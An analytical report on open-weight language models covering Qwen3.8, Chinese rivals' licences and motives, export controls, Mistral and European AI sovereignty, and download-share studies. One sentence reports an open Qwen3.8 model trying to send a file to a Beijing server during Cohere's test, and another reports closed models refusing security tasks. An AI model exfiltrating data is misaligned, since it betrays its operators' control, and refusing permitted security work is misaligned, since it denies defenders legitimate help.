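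Alibaba released Qwen3.8 in stages, starting with a paid preview in July 2026. TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026) reported the full launch on 3 August. The weights followed late on 12 August, according to 凤凰网's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026). The published model has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active. It accepts only text and always writes out its reasoning before answering. Alibaba's hosted version also accepts images, can skip the reasoning, and handles a million tokens at once by default. A model provider that earns more than $50 million in twelve months needs a commercial licence from Alibaba to host the model, according to Vercel's *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*.

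Two days later Alibaba released a much smaller Qwen3.8 with 27 billion parameters. Diario TI's *Alibaba abre Qwen3.8-27B para despliegues en infraestructura propia* reports that it accepts text, images and video and is licensed under Apache 2.0. Alibaba therefore attached fewer conditions to this model, which a user can run on one good machine, than to the larger one, which most customers would have to rent.

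### Changes in the Qwen team

Lin Junyang, who led Qwen's technical work and oversaw its open-source projects, announced in early March 2026 that he was stepping down. Business Standard's *Alibaba Group's AI wizard who warned of US-China tech gap steps down*, a Bloomberg report, noted that Alibaba's shares fell by as much as 5.3% in Hong Kong, partly because of a broader sell-off in AI stocks. A staff scientist, Binyuan Hui, and an intern, Kaixin Li, announced their departures at the same time, according to The News International's *Alibaba’s Qwen AI division head resigns shortly after new product launch*. None of the three gave a reason. DonanımHaber reported that one contributor to the project wrote publicly to Lin that leaving had not been Lin's choice. This is weak evidence that Alibaba pushed him out, which neither Lin nor the company has confirmed.

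Zhou Jingren, the chief technology officer of Alibaba's cloud business, ran the team in the meantime. In September Alibaba gave the job to Liu Dayiheng, who had led the initial training of Qwen models. The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team* reported the appointment, citing two employees, and 杨 (2026), in *消息称刘大一恒将出任阿里千问大模型新负责人*, cited the programme of Alibaba's own conference, which listed him in the role. In November an online publisher claimed that Zhou Hao, who leads the later stages of training, had left as well. Alibaba denied it and said it would sue, according to TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief’s departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026).

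The dates don't support a link between Lin's departure and the closed Qwen4-Max very well. Alibaba kept its Max models closed while Lin was there, and published its largest model ever five months after he left.

### DeepSeek, Moonshot and the rest

Alibaba's main Chinese rivals publish fewer models, and most of them are large. The table lists each company's newest model line. Where the newest model's licence may differ from the one listed, the table gives the name of the model that the listed licence covers.

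| Maker | Newest line | Total parameters | Licence | Main income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 and V4.1 | Around or above 1 trillion for the largest | MIT (R1) | Selling access to its models |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | Moonshot's own | Subscriptions, access for developers, a share of hosts' revenue |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | Around or above 1 trillion for the largest | MIT (GLM-4.5) | Installing models for organisations, selling access |
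| MiniMax | M series | 230 billion (M2) | MIT (M2) | Consumer apps, selling access |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6 | Around or above 1 trillion for the largest | MIT (MiMo-V2-Flash) | Phones, appliances, cars |

The figures for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Xiaomi come from ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, which noted in October that none of the three had yet passed two trillion parameters.

Liang Wenfeng, who runs the hedge fund High-Flyer, founded **DeepSeek** in 2023 and paid for its early work with the fund's money, so it didn't begin with outside investors who expected a return. Its V3 model of December 2024 and the reasoning model R1, which followed a month later, each have 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. DeepSeek trained both on Nvidia's H800, a chip whose performance Nvidia had reduced to comply with American export rules. Lambert and Brand write that DeepSeek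 makes a few large models that people mostly use through hosts, while Alibaba makes many small ones that people download.

**Moonshot AI** moved from Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, to K3 within a year. In October 2026 it launched K3.1 Pro, which the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as K3 with a much larger final stage of training. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* adds that Moonshot also replaced part of the network so that long texts take less computation. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model is the same size as K3 and has much the same licence conditions, but costs a third less through Moonshot's service, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

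Moonshot's revenue has grown quickly. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8* cites a Bloomberg report that the company reached $300 million in annual recurring revenue in June 2026 and planned to go public in as little as six months. That figure projects revenue from current subscriptions and contracts over a full year, so Moonshot had not necessarily earned that much.

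**Z.ai and MiniMax** listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, which required them to disclose how they make money. Z.ai, founded by researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing, earned most of its revenue from installing models on customers' own computers, according to its prospectus. Publishing weights costs such a company little, because customers pay it to set the models up. MiniMax earned most of its revenue from apps for the public, including the companion app Talkie, and most of it outside China. **Xiaomi** has the least need to charge for a model, because it can use one to make its phones and cars more attractive.

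These suppliers aren't fully independent of each other. Besides its stake in Moonshot, Alibaba has invested in MiniMax, according to Business Standard. Alibaba may not be able to decide what these companies publish, but a change in its policy might affect them as well as Qwen.

### Why the companies give weights away

Alibaba's motive is the easiest for outsiders to infer. A free model brings developers to Qwen, and some of them then rent Alibaba's computers to run it. The company's choices are consistent with this plan. It recommends its paid service on the model card for the free weights, keeps image input and other useful features for that service, and asks large rival hosts to buy a licence. It has pledged more than $53 billion for AI and computing infrastructure, and The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports a target of 20 gigawatts of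 data-centre capacity by 2032. Alibaba presumably expects to rent out much of that capacity.

It is less certain that the plan will make money. When Lin resigned, analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence wrote that making money from AI was still Alibaba's key challenge and that its cloud division brought in only a small share of its profit. The explanation also doesn't apply to DeepSeek or Moonshot, which have no large cloud business.

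The need to win trust abroad probably matters more for those companies. A foreign bank may hesitate to send its documents to a service in China, but it can run Kimi on its own machines. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers gained trust by publishing their weights and designs, but lost revenue by doing so. Moonshot's history fits this argument, because the company became known outside China mainly through its open models, from K2 on.

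A model can be widely downloaded without being fully trusted. Jin and colleagues found that researchers at American companies cite Qwen and DeepSeek in their papers, but that American patents often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude and almost never mention the Chinese models. They attribute this to lawyers and compliance staff being wary of naming Chinese models. Timing could also explain part of the difference. The US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, so few applications for inventions built on R1 would have appeared before the middle of 2026.

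A shortage of chips gives a company another reason to publish its model, because other people can then run it on their own chips when the company can't serve everybody who wants it. Chinese developers do face such a shortage. Lin told a forum in Beijing in January 2026 that OpenAI put a massive amount of its computing power into research, while at Alibaba "just meeting delivery demands consumes most of our resources". Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers after launching K3.

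Lin, however, was explaining why Chinese companies would struggle to overtake American ones, not why Alibaba publishes its models. Moonshot's revenue-sharing deal with Amazon is better evidence, because it lets Moonshot earn money from chips it could never have bought. Under a plain MIT licence, Moonshot would have had no claim to that money. A chip shortage therefore explains why a company wants others to host its model, but it's a weaker reason to let them do so for free.

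In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company lost little by publishing, that engineers take pride in seeing others build on their work, and that openness was more a matter of culture than of business. He had an interest in looking generous, but DeepSeek did publish detailed papers along with its weights and release R1 under a licence that let any competitor sell it.

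Outsiders also improve the models they download. Jin and colleagues compared 189 official American and Chinese models with 1,792 community versions on the same Hugging Face leaderboard, using results up to March 2025. In every size class, the best community versions repeatedly matched or beat the official ones. The advantage was largest for models under 10 billion parameters and shrank for bigger ones. Developers can tune a model to do well on a known set of tests, so part of the gain may not carry over to ordinary use. Alibaba also may not profit when outsiders improve a small Qwen model, because its competitors can learn from their methods as easily as it can.

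The Chinese government encourages open releases. The national five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 promoted open-source communities, and Xi Jinping called for open-source development at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in 2026. That support makes publishing safer for a company that already wants to do it. It can't explain why Alibaba released the Qwen 3.8 flagship but withheld the ones before and after, because it applied to all of them.

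Competition explains the 3.8 release better. In July Moonshot had promised to release K3's weights but was still selling access through its own app and service, and The Decoder suggested that Alibaba announced an open flagship partly to break K3's momentum. The timing fits, since Alibaba had never released a Max model's weights before. But Moonshot published another model openly, K3.1 Pro, on 4 November, and Alibaba still launched Qwen4-Max without weights twelve days later.

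Alibaba's cloud business explains most of what the company does, including its stricter terms for large models. Moonshot looks like a young company that first needed attention abroad and is now trying to make money from it. DeepSeek is the hardest to explain by revenue alone.

### Did American export controls cause the openness?

In a broader explanation, Jin and colleagues argue that US restrictions on China's access to advanced chips since 2022 have made open models more valuable there, because nobody abroad can cut off a model that a company runs and adapts on its own.

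Their main test uses GitHub, where programmers share code. They counted forks, the copies that developers make of a project to work on it, in the weeks around four events: the CHIPS Act, a law subsidising American chip production, in August 2022, and the export-control rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They compared projects related to language models with other projects, and activity they attributed to China with activity they attributed to the United States. The comparison with other projects is meant to control for anything that affected all programming in one country at the time.

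Weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project in the Chinese group and 0.012 in the American group. The difference of 0.131 amounts to one extra fork per project every seven or eight weeks. Jin and colleagues report that the gap was widest around the export controls that directly limited access to computing power.

The paper's method of assigning forks to countries is a serious weakness. The researchers did not know where most developers were, so they used the time of day. They counted any fork up to and including hour 17 as Chinese and any later one as American. GitHub's public records use Coordinated Universal Time. If the paper does too, the Chinese group covers 18 of 24 hours and includes developers in Berlin at lunchtime and New York at breakfast. An equal rise in forks at every hour would then make the Chinese figure three times the American one. The actual ratio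 is about twelve, so the long window can't explain all of the difference, but the "Chinese" figure is closer to a count of forks made anywhere outside the American afternoon.

Other events also fell close to the four dates. The image generator Stable Diffusion came out two weeks after the CHIPS Act. DeepSeek published V3 in the fourth week after the December 2024 controls, and its popularity would have raised interest in language models regardless of the controls. The comparison with other projects can't remove either effect, because both releases drew people to AI projects in particular. The week before the October 2022 controls was China's National Day holiday, so some recovery in activity was due anyway.

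The paper's other evidence has a similar problem. After 2022, Chinese researchers published more and more papers on making AI run with less computing power, compared with American researchers. But this is measured by the difference in the number of papers, and Chinese AI research as a whole was growing quickly, so it would have produced more papers on efficiency even if its priorities had stayed the same.

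Jin and colleagues write only that containment "is associated" with the rise of an open ecosystem, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. Forks show what developers wanted to use, not why companies chose to publish. Policy documents in both countries favoured open-source AI before the chip controls tightened. To show that the controls caused releases, researchers would need something like a comparison of what companies published before and after losing access to chips with what similar companies that kept access published over the same period.

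The argument is still plausible, because a Chinese company that worries about losing access to American technology has good reason to prefer a model it can run itself. But this is a reason to want open models from others, and the company would need another reason to give away its own.

### When companies hold weights back

Short delays between opening a model to paying users and publishing its weights have become normal. Moonshot opened K3.1 Pro to paying users on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed that it published them on 4 November. Alibaba followed the same order with Qwen3.8. For a couple of weeks, people can get a much-discussed model only from its maker, and some who sign up then will remain customers.

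So far, fear of misuse has led companies to alter their models more than to withhold them. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that pushed the boundaries of what AI can do in cyberattacks, according to UA.News' *Moonshot curbed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro*. It removed material on hacking from the training data before publishing K3.1 Pro. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model solved 81% of the problems, and a version without the restrictions solved 90.5%. Nobody outside the company has checked those results. Moonshot's table, which IT之家 reprinted, gives DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 85.7% on the same test, so Moonshot kept its published model below a level that a Chinese rival had already reached.

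Qwen4-Max is the clearest recent case of a company withholding its best model. Alibaba may want the revenue, which would fit its treatment of earlier Max models. Another possible reason is security, since Bloomberg reports in The Straits Times that a series of incidents had raised concern about open-weight models. In one of them, Stan writes, the Canadian company Cohere saw an open Qwen3.8 model try to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test. Alibaba kept the weights closed even though it had removed data meant to improve attack skills from Qwen4-Max's training, much as Moonshot had done with K3.1 Pro.

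The third possibility is that the Chinese government's planned export rules made Alibaba cautious. On 16 October the government proposed export licences for models above certain thresholds, one of which is two trillion parameters. Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion. But Moonshot faced the same proposal and went ahead with a larger model. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so ChinaTalk saw a reason for companies to publish before the rule took effect. Moonshot may also have felt safer because it had already published K3, on which the new model is built.

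The simplest explanation for Alibaba keeping its flagship models closed is money. It kept its Max models closed long before anyone proposed licences, and it says that smaller Qwen4 models will be available soon. Small models running on laptops take little business from Alibaba's cloud, but a rival could host a free flagship in its own data centre and take the customers Alibaba is building for. If Alibaba sees it this way, people who run small models can expect new Qwens for years, while organisations that want an open model near the frontier will depend more on Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

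Moonshot's planned share sale will put pressure on that arrangement, since new shareholders may ask why other companies get to sell Moonshot's main product. Z.ai's experience suggests they won't necessarily get their way, as it has kept publishing GLM models since its own listing in January. But Z.ai has income from installation work, which Moonshot lacks.

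## Mistral and the European case for building models

Europeans who build on Qwen or Kimi cannot make Alibaba or Moonshot publish the next version. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral AI in Paris, considers this a reason for Europe to build its own models. Mistral sells such models, so his argument needs checking against what the company has done and against the views of people who think Europe doesn't need its own.

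### Mistral's changing terms

Arthur Mensch founded Mistral with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix in April 2023, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Mistral AI*. Mensch had worked at Google DeepMind, and the other two at Meta. That September, the company posted a download link for Mistral 7B, which beat a Meta model nearly twice its size in Mistral's own tests. In December it followed with Mixtral 8x7B, which popularized the mixture-of-experts design among open models. Mistral released both models under the Apache 2.0 license.

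Mistral changed course in February 2024, when it withheld the weights of its new flagship, Mistral Large, and sold access through its own service and Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft also invested €15 million in the company.

| Model | Date | Total parameters | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 7 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 47 billion | Apache 2.0 |
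| Mistral Large | February 2024 | Not disclosed | Closed |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 123 billion | Published for research only |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | Not disclosed | Closed |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | About 1,050 billion | Published, but hosts need a licence |

Mistral kept publishing some smaller models under Apache 2.0 during these years and mostly restricted the ones that customers would pay for, much as Alibaba does. Users could predict neither the license terms nor the timing of releases. When Mistral announced Medium 3, it hinted that it would open up a large model within weeks (Willison, 2025), but Large 3 came out seven months later.

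Mistral roughly kept to its schedule for Large 4. It opened a preview on 6 October 2026 and promised in its announcement to release the weights by the end of the month. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* gave a specific date, 27 October. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 29 October, according to news.at and Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026). Mistral had improved the model since the preview. The announcement listed 49 billion active parameters, while the documentation for the published version lists 52 billion.

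The Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License makes Large 4 less open than Large 3, because hosts now need Mistral's permission. On the day it released Large 3, Mistral listed Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and several smaller companies as hosts. Microsoft and Nvidia are among the companies that already offer Large 4, according to Le Café du Geek's *Mistral Large 4 dévoile ses poids* (2026). But if Mistral raises its prices, customers who can't run the model themselves can only move to a host that Mistral has approved.

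### Owners, customers and computing power

Mistral has raised nearly €6 billion from investors since 2023, more than half of it in September 2026.

| Round | Amount | Valuation | Led by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | €105 million | About €240 million | Lightspeed |
| December 2023 | €385 million | About €2 billion | Andreessen Horowitz |
| June 2024 | About €600 million, partly debt | About €5.8 billion | General Catalyst |
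| September 2025 | €1.7 billion | €11.7 billion | ASML |
| September 2026 | €3 billion | Over €21 billion | Samsung, PSG Equity, Scaleup Europe Fund |

Mistral's law firm, Orrick (2026), confirms the size of the company's first funding round. Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025) gives the terms of the 2025 round. Landauro and Howcroft reported the latest round for Reuters in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*, and they note that the European Union backs the Scaleup Europe Fund.

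American venture capital firms led the early rounds, and industrial companies led later ones. ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print advanced chips, invested €1.3 billion in 2025 for about 11% of the company. Investors in the 2026 round together bought about 14%. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists among its investors the French state investment bank Bpifrance, the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg, Nvidia, Salesforce's investment arm and funds managed by BlackRock. In November a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom invested another €100 million, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Deutsche Telekom beteiligt sich an französischem KI-Entwickler Mistral AI* (2026). Mistral is a European company under European law, but Americans and Koreans own a good part of it.

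Mistral has more than 125 large companies as customers, including Airbus, HSBC and its shareholder ASML. Gizmodo's *Mistral CEO Says the Pope's Comments Are a Big Problem* reports that the French armed forces have a deal to use Mistral's models and software.

Much of the new money is going into data centres. Mensch wants to train on Mistral's own machines and rent out computing power, according to The Paypers' *Mistral raises EUR 3 billion in funding*. The company trained Large 4 in two months on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its European data centres, according to The Straits Times' *France’s Mistral unveils ‘Le Chonk’, its latest model in sovereign AI push*. It has also borrowed $830 million for a data centre near Paris, according to heise's *Mistral AI*. Best Practice AI's *What is the recent moves by Mistral to raise finance?* also reports a €1.2 billion project in Sweden and a target of 200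 megawatts in total by 2027.

ioplus.nl, a Dutch technology site, reports a further plan for 1 gigawatt by 2030. Alibaba's target is 20 gigawatts two years later. The gap in money is larger still. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may go public at a value of $2 trillion, which is more than 80 times what investors think Mistral is worth.

### Publicly funded models

Universities and public research centres have built European models on much smaller budgets. **Apertus**, the Swiss model, is the largest they have finished. Researchers in Lisbon lead the group of universities and companies behind **EuroLLM**, and Charles University in Prague leads the consortium of 20 organisations behind **OpenEuroLLM**.

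| Project | Size | Languages | Public money | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 8 and 70 billion parameters | More than 1,000 in the training data | About 20 million Swiss francs for the wider Swiss AI Initiative over four years, plus supercomputer time | Weights, code and documented data |
| EuroLLM | 1.7 to 22 billion | 35, including all 24 official EU languages | EU research grants and supercomputer time | Weights under Apache 2.0, with technical reports |
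| OpenEuroLLM | Final models due by early 2028 | All official EU languages and several others | €37.4 million in total, of which €20.6 million comes from an EU programme | Plans to publish weights, code and data documentation |

In one funding round, Mistral raised 80 times OpenEuroLLM's entire budget. This comparison somewhat understates OpenEuroLLM's resources, because public projects also get time on state-owned supercomputers that their budgets don't include. Still, the gap suggests that Mistral can afford to build a trillion-parameter model and OpenEuroLLM can't.

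The public models are good enough for many ordinary jobs, such as translating a form, sorting letters or answering questions about a set of documents. They matter most for languages that commercial developers neglect. Malta and Latvia are small markets for a company like Alibaba, but EuroLLM's developers set out to cover Maltese and Latvian from the start. Auditors can also check what data Apertus was trained on.

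Models from the public projects can't replace the ones that write large programs, work for hours with software tools or search code for security flaws. Those abilities come partly from size and partly from long, expensive training on scored attempts at tasks, and the public projects have done far less of that training. Apertus also needs a lot of computation for what it does. The larger version is a dense model, so it uses more computation per token than Large 4, which is fifteen times the size.

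A public project has one political advantage over every company in the market. Taxpayers pay for it, and parliaments and ministries can decide what its next version should be for, or decide not to fund one.

### What Mensch argues

In this debate, sovereignty over AI means a state's ability to keep using, auditing and changing the AI it needs without the consent of another state or a firm. The US order that shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 made many Europeans doubt that they had it. *Fable 5 & Mythos 5 Europe's Wake Up Call*, a paper on the site of France's Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, describes the order as the arrival of a long-feared "kill switch". It lists precedents: Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 because of American sanctions, and Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, lost access to American digital services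 after the United States sanctioned him in 2025.

The precedents are real but limited. Adobe soon got an American licence and restored its service, and the sanctions on Guillou applied to one person rather than a country. According to the paper, a large or lasting cut-off of ordinary office software is unlikely. The Anthropic order is stronger evidence, because it affected every customer in Europe on the same evening.

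Mistral defines sovereignty differently, as something an organisation has. Its funding announcement lists four conditions: data that stay inside the organisation, models it can control and customise, private computing power, and systems it can audit. None of them requires a European model. A bank in Frankfurt that runs Qwen on its own servers would meet all four about as well as one that runs Mistral Large 4. Mistral seems to accept this, since in August it began selling access to GLM-5.3, a model from Z.ai in Beijing.

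So the case for building models in Europe needs something more, and Mensch supplied it in October 2026. His argument has three premises:

1. Models have owners.
2. Owners set the terms.
3. People who use someone else's open models have no say in the next release.

He concludes that Europe has to build its own models. He had raised this concern earlier, in his foreword to a Mistral policy paper, where he wrote that a technological gap was leaving Europeans "increasingly reliant on foreign dominance" and that one consequence was a weaker voice in the world.

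All three premises are true, at least for models near the frontier. Even an Apache-licensed model has a copyright holder who decided to release it. Owners set the terms, though they can't change them afterwards for a copy released under an irrevocable licence. Owners can also withhold future models, as Alibaba did in November when it kept Qwen4-Max closed three months after publishing the 3.8 flagship. Mistral's customers have also seen it keep later models closed after open releases.

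That last fact complicates the conclusion, because a German company has no say over Large 5 either. Mensch's argument works only if Europeans have more influence over a European owner than over a Chinese one, and if the European owner stays close enough to the frontier for that influence to be worth having.

Europeans have more influence over Mistral than over a Chinese developer such as Moonshot. European courts can enforce Mistral's contracts, the EU can pass laws that bind it, and France can block a foreign takeover of a company in a sensitive technology. Governments are also among its shareholders and customers. But France holds most of that power. Estonia would depend on a foreign company whether it chose Mistral or Moonshot, although it shares a legal system, a market and, for the most part, an alliance with France.

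It is less certain whether Mistral can keep up. Large 4 ranks behind Chinese open models on a widely used index of general ability, according to the company's own model card, and before October Mistral had gone five months without a major release. Mistral also depends on Nvidia, and therefore on the US government, for the chips it would need to train Large 5.

### The case for using other people's models

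Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued in a speech in September 2026 that Europe can benefit from AI without developing frontier models itself. She had sounded more ambitious in May, when she claimed that Europe had the "right conditions" to become a global leader in AI. *AI: Mensch's Realism vs. Brussels' Rhetoric* (Szczepanski, 2026) contrasted that claim with Mensch's evidence to the French National Assembly the same month. Mensch listed Europe's weaknesses, which were too little investment, slow administration, expensive or late energy projects and governments that don't use their purchases to support local industry, but he still thought Europe could gain some leverage.

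The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has made the best historical case for von der Leyen's position, though he wasn't writing about Europe. Green European Journal's *Beyond the Race* summarises his argument that the country that gains most from a technology with many uses is the one that spreads it most widely through its economy, which need not be the one that invented it. He points to steam power in Britain and electricity in the United States. On this view, Europe would gain more from teaching hospitals and factories to use AI than from spending the same money on training a model that ranks fifth.

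The comparison with electricity only partly holds. A factory that bought a generator in 1900 could keep it even if the seller's government objected, whereas a company that rents a closed American model can lose access to it overnight. Ding's argument is therefore much stronger for open-weight models than for closed ones, and it assumes that someone will keep publishing open-weight models.

An essay from VUB, a university in Brussels, reaches a similar conclusion for more pessimistic reasons. It argues that Europe would fail if it tried to compete at the frontier. The best models help their makers build better ones and attract the best researchers, which is why even Meta, Microsoft and xAI struggle to keep up with Anthropic and OpenAI. A US government that reserved the best AI for Americans would also be unlikely to let foreigners buy the chips to build a rival. The essay recommends that Europe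 give up full sovereignty in exchange for mutual dependence, so that neither side of the Atlantic could cut off the other without seriously harming itself.

Europe has something to bargain with, since nobody can make the most advanced chips without ASML's machines. But if the Netherlands stopped ASML's exports, American companies would feel it over months and years as they tried to expand, while Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 within hours. Mutual dependence might discourage a long cut-off, but it wouldn't help a company get through the first few weeks of one.

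Other countries have chosen to adapt foreign open models. Singapore's national AI programme built the latest version of SEA-LION, its model for Southeast Asian languages, on Alibaba's Qwen. The Singaporean bank OCBC uses open models, including DeepSeek's, in more than 30 internal tools. Both examples come from UA.News' *French AI company Mistral opens Singapore headquarters*, which relays a Fortune report. Singapore got a model that suits its region for a small fraction of the cost of training one from scratch. If Alibaba stops releasing open models, Singapore will have to build on another company's, but several are available.

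Companies that buy AI have less reason than governments to care who owns it. Ecosia, a Berlin search engine, replaced Mistral with open models, including Chinese ones. Max Junestrand, who runs the Swedish legal software company Legora, is also sceptical of the case for European models. He has a commercial interest, because Legora does best when it can use whichever model works best for lawyers.

Ecosia's decision is embarrassing for Mistral, because one would expect a Berlin company with a social mission to be an easy customer. It is weaker evidence about whether Europe needs Mistral. Ecosia could leave because it had other models to use, and it can switch again if a Chinese developer disappoints it. Mistral's survival helps preserve that freedom by giving Ecosia one more supplier to choose from.

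The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* argues that adopting Chinese open models uncritically "simply substitutes one dependency for another". This is too strong, because people who have downloaded Qwen depend on Alibaba only for future versions. That dependence is serious only if they need those versions soon and can't get an equivalent elsewhere.

But the centre also doubts the European alternative. It considers Mistral short of the frontier and estimates that Europe hosts only 5–6% of the world's AI computing power, compared with roughly 75% in the United States. It recommends that European governments use their purchases, worth about €2 trillion a year, to reduce the most dangerous dependencies, and that they prepare for the misuse of powerful models they don't control.

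### A hospital, a defence ministry and a software firm

Suppose a hospital wants a model to turn doctors' notes into discharge letters. It is limited in where it can send patients' records, and it has to test the system thoroughly before anyone relies on it. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model takes up 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, so it fits on one good graphics card in the hospital's own server room.

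Mensch is right that this hospital has no say in the next Qwen, but that hardly matters, because the hospital would have to repeat its tests for each new model and doesn't want one every few months. If it does want a new model, it can use Small 4 from Mistral or one from Google. A closed service would be a much greater risk because it could be withdrawn in an afternoon. A European model has an added benefit for the hospital mainly if it works well in a language that the others handle badly, or if the hospital's managers don't trust a Chinese model's training, which is a question of testing rather than ownership.

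Mensch's argument is much stronger for a defence ministry. The ministry's opponents will use the newest models they can get to look for holes in its networks, so last year's model loses value quickly. The ministry can't rely on a Chinese company's goodwill in a crisis, and after June it can't be sure of an American service either. Closed models may also refuse security work. According to Mistral, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero on a test of reproducing and then repairing real security flaws because they decline the tasks.

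Even with Large 4, the ministry still depends on suppliers. Mistral trained the public version to refuse malicious requests and reserves a variant for advanced security work for vetted partners under contract. The ministry could fine-tune the public weights to do more, if it has the staff, or ask Mistral for the reserved variant. If it asks, its position would be roughly that of a partner in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, except that the supplier is under French jurisdiction. A careful ministry would want that variant's weights on its own machines and a contract that includes the next version.

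The supplier also does not have to come from the buyer's own country. Singapore's defence ministry approached Mistral in 2024, presumably because a French company offered an alternative to American and Chinese suppliers. For this reason, Mistral would be useful to many countries even if it never caught up in general ability, as long as it was good enough at the specific work they needed.

A small software firm, such as a ten-person maker of invoicing software, has the least reason to pay for sovereignty. It will probably rent a model by the token and choose on price and quality. Mistral's Large 4 costs $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens, about a third and a fifth, respectively, of what Moonshot charges for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If another model is better at reading invoices, the firm can switch within days. Marjorie Janiewicz, Mistral's chief commercial officer, has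 said that the company plans to compete with Chinese developers through engineers who work directly with customers, an advantage that does not depend on where the weights came from.

But these decisions affect each other. If every software firm and hospital sensibly picks the cheapest good model, Mistral may not earn enough to train the one that the defence ministry needs, and no single customer's loyalty would save the company. That is a reason for governments to pay for a European supplier out of defence or research budgets, as a form of insurance, and to ask for guaranteed access to future weights in return. It is a poor reason to tell hospitals and small firms which model to use. Mistral supports both policies, but it would gain from either, so its support doesn't help in choosing between them.

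## How concentrated the use of open-weight models is

Hospitals and software firms that choose models independently may still end up using the same one. Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of open-weight language models, but its lead depends heavily on what researchers count. Chinese developers account for 56% of downloads in one careful study and 17.1% in another.

### Two counts of the same platform

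Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. By March 2026 people had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times from Hugging Face, American ones 723 million times and European ones 163 million times. Qwen alone had 942 million downloads, about twice as many as Llama. The Chinese total passed the American one only in late July 2025.

They also found that Qwen was the base for 69% of new derivatives uploaded in February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024. All Chinese models together accounted for 70%, so developers hardly built on the other Chinese families. February was an unusually strong month for Qwen because Alibaba had just released Qwen3.5. Since May 2025, Qwen's share had more typically been somewhat above 40%. A separate Stanford analysis, summarised in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, found that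 63% of new fine-tuned models in September 2025 used a Chinese base.

Longpre and colleagues examined 851,000 models of every kind and 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. For models created in the last year of that period, they attribute 17.1% of downloads to China and 15.8% to the United States. They attribute another 33.8% to individuals with no stated affiliation and 23.8% to international or online groups.

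| | Lambert and Brand | Longpre and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | About 1,500 language models | 851,000 models of all kinds |
| Period of the shares below | November 2023 to March 2026 | August 2024 to August 2025 |
| One download | Any request for a model file | One per user per day |
| Left out | Image generators and models that only classify or compare text | Models with fewer than 200 downloads, and those more than a year old |
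| Who gets the credit | The company that made the model | Whoever uploaded the copy |
| China | 56% | 17.1% |
| United States | 36% | 15.8% |

Much of the difference comes from how downloads are credited. If someone downloads a compressed copy of Qwen from a volunteer group's page, Longpre and colleagues credit the group in their 17.1% figure, so the download doesn't count toward China's share. In some of their other charts, they credit the original maker. They also count downloads of image generators, speech models and small text classifiers, so Alibaba and DeepSeek compete for share with many more suppliers.

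Repeated downloads also affect the figures. A company's automatic tests may fetch the same small model hundreds of times a day, and Lambert and Brand count every request. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reproduces a table from the same project as Longpre's paper that gives China 44.2% of downloads in 2025 and the United States 27.9%. The table's shares imply about 6.1 billion downloads in total, nearly three times what the paper counted over five years, so the table can't have removed repeats in the same way. The paper says that the project's public dashboard uses cruder data and that the resulting differences are slight, but the difference between 17% and 44% is large.

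Other counts from 2025 are close to the higher figure. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) found that Chinese developers accounted for over 45% of public downloads of top open models, counting downloads within a year of each model's release. Hugging Face (2026) put China's share over the past year at 41%. These counts are all based on Hugging Face's download records, so they don't confirm each other independently.

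The two studies agree more closely on how China compares with the United States. Longpre and colleagues' data end in August 2025 with China slightly ahead. Lambert and Brand also found China only slightly ahead at the start of that month, by 23 million downloads. By March 2026 the gap had grown to 428 million.

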